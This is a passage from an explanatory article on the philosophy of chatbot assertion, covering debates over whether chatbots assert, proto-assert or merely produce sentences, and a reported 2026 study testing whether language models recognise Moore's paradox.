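Williams and Bayne give several reasons to think that chatbots might be different. Developers train them to produce true and informative sentences, so informing people is arguably part of what they are for. They also seem to do different things with sentences, such as asking, warning and pretending. People object to a false sentence in answer to a factual question, but not in a story that a user requested. Chatbots also often defend their claims when challenged, or withdraw them when shown to be wrong.

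One might object that chatbots don't understand their own words, have no beliefs or intentions, or can't keep track of what their listeners think. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue instead that a speaker can assert something only if its listeners can sanction it for breaking the norms of assertion. This requires that listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to their doing so, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Williams and Bayne discuss this objection at length.

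Butlin and Viebahn think chatbots meet the tracking requirement, because users can learn how reliable a chatbot is. Some chatbots may also be sensitive to this tracking, since human ratings shape their behaviour during training. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for any current chatbot. A chatbot would probably have to be conscious or care about something for the loss to be bad for it. They compare chatbots to a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough complaints the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself, but the complaints don't punish it.

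By this standard, taking a point away from a model for each wrong answer isn't a sanction either. In methods such as TruthRL, the lost point makes similar answers less likely, much as the complaints recalibrate the thermometer. Losing the point could also be bad for the model, but only if the model has interests, and we can't tell that from how often it abstains.

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever suggest a way around such objections. Williams and Bayne report that Cappelen and Dever think existing theories of assertion depend too much on accidental features of human communication, and that a more abstract theory could cover machine-learning systems. Williams and Bayne reply that the two neither supply such a theory nor show that it would be better than existing ones.

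Perhaps someone else makes the assertion through the chatbot, as when a father sends his young daughter to a shop to ask for flour. With a general-purpose chatbot, it is hard to say who that would be, because nobody chose or approved the particular sentence. The idea works better when an organization endorses a system's outputs in advance, like a police department that lets an AI system issue traffic fines. A hospital that endorses every answer scoring above 0.9 might count as asserting those answers itself. Whether it met Lackey's norm would then depend on whether it is reasonable for the *hospital* to believe them, which depends largely on how well it has checked the system's track record.

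Another proposal is that users only pretend that chatbots assert things, as children pretend that a cardboard box is a fire engine. Williams and Bayne object that this treats chatbots as too much like calculators. They propose instead that chatbots make "proto-assertions", like a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. She understands some of what she says and responds to correction, but she may lack other abilities that full assertion requires. On their account, we should expect a proto-asserter to get a mixed result on Butlin and Viebahn's conditions.

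One worry is that the self-calibrating thermometer also gets a mixed result. But it has no understanding and can't defend a reading, so it is much further from full assertion than a chatbot is. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel doubt that anything can be a speech act to some degree, since a person has either made a promise or not. The toddler seems to be a good counterexample, at least for assertion.

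Engineers may not need to settle whether a system's answer counts as an assertion. Someone who reads "Erlangen" and takes it for a recorded fact will end up with the same belief whether the system asserted it, half-asserted it or did neither. Norms of assertion protect listeners as well as govern speakers, so the people who set the cutoff still have reason to ask how users will interpret a plain answer.

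### Moore's paradox in language models

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore discussed sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Such a sentence may well be true, since it can rain without the speaker knowing, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that a speaker who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it, and then denies that she does. This conflict doesn't arise if she is only reading the sentence aloud.

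In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues reported the first test of whether language models recognize this. They tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, each with step-by-step reasoning on and off. They took 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed", and added one of three endings: "but I don't believe that", "but that's okay" or "but it isn't". They told the models that someone called Robin had sincerely made the statement, and asked whether it made sense.

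Overall, the models accepted the "okay" sentences most often, Moore's sentences less often, and the contradictions least often, which is the same order in which people rank them. The only exception was Haiku with reasoning turned on. Rewording the second half of Moore's sentences, or inserting other material before it, did not make any family of models accept them more often, so the models were probably not just responding to a familiar string of words.

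In another test, a teacher asks Robin to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. The sentence is "The side gate is closed", and Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." As a check, Robin sometimes says, "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which is not on the worksheet. The table shows how much, in percentage points, the classroom setting changed the share of sentences that the models accepted.

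| Sentence | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's sentence, first half read from the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
| Moore's sentence, not on the worksheet | −4 | +10 |
| "Okay" sentence | +6 | +15 |

The large increase for the worksheet sentence suggests that the models distinguish asserting from reading aloud. Zheng and colleagues then investigated whether the models reach these judgements by reasoning about the speaker. They described 12 situations that Robin might be in and asked each model how likely she was to make various statements in each. They also gave each model a statement and asked which situations Robin might be in. A model that works out what Robin means from what she would say should give matching answers to the two kinds of question.

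In one situation, Robin has engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but believes that it isn't. Under Lackey's norm, she could say, "The skywalk is safe, but I do not believe it is." Under a norm of asserting only what one believes, she would instead say that it isn't safe. The Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models mostly followed the belief norm, and almost every model tested predicted that Robin would call the skywalk unsafe, despite her evidence.

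But when these models interpreted Moore's sentence, many of them treated Robin's situation on the skywalk as a possible explanation for it. Of the situations in which a model's own ratings implied that Robin would not say the sentence, the model still counted 2% to 34% as possible, depending on the model family. With reasoning turned on, the range rose to 27–58%. Moore's name appeared in more than 89% of the written reasoning from the Qwen models and Haiku. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and do not derive it from what assertion requires of a speaker.

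The mismatch may be partly reasonable. Someone who thinks Robin would almost never say this still has to explain it if she does, and someone's fear of a safe skywalk is a fairly good explanation. The researchers may have hidden this kind of reasoning by sorting the ratings into "possible" and "not possible". They also caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its judgement.

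The results bear only indirectly on abstention. The experiments used sentences about belief and left those with "but I don't know" for later work, although those matter more to the case for Williamson's norm. Every sentence was also Robin's, so a model could judge them all as people do and still answer "Erlangen" when it was only guessing.
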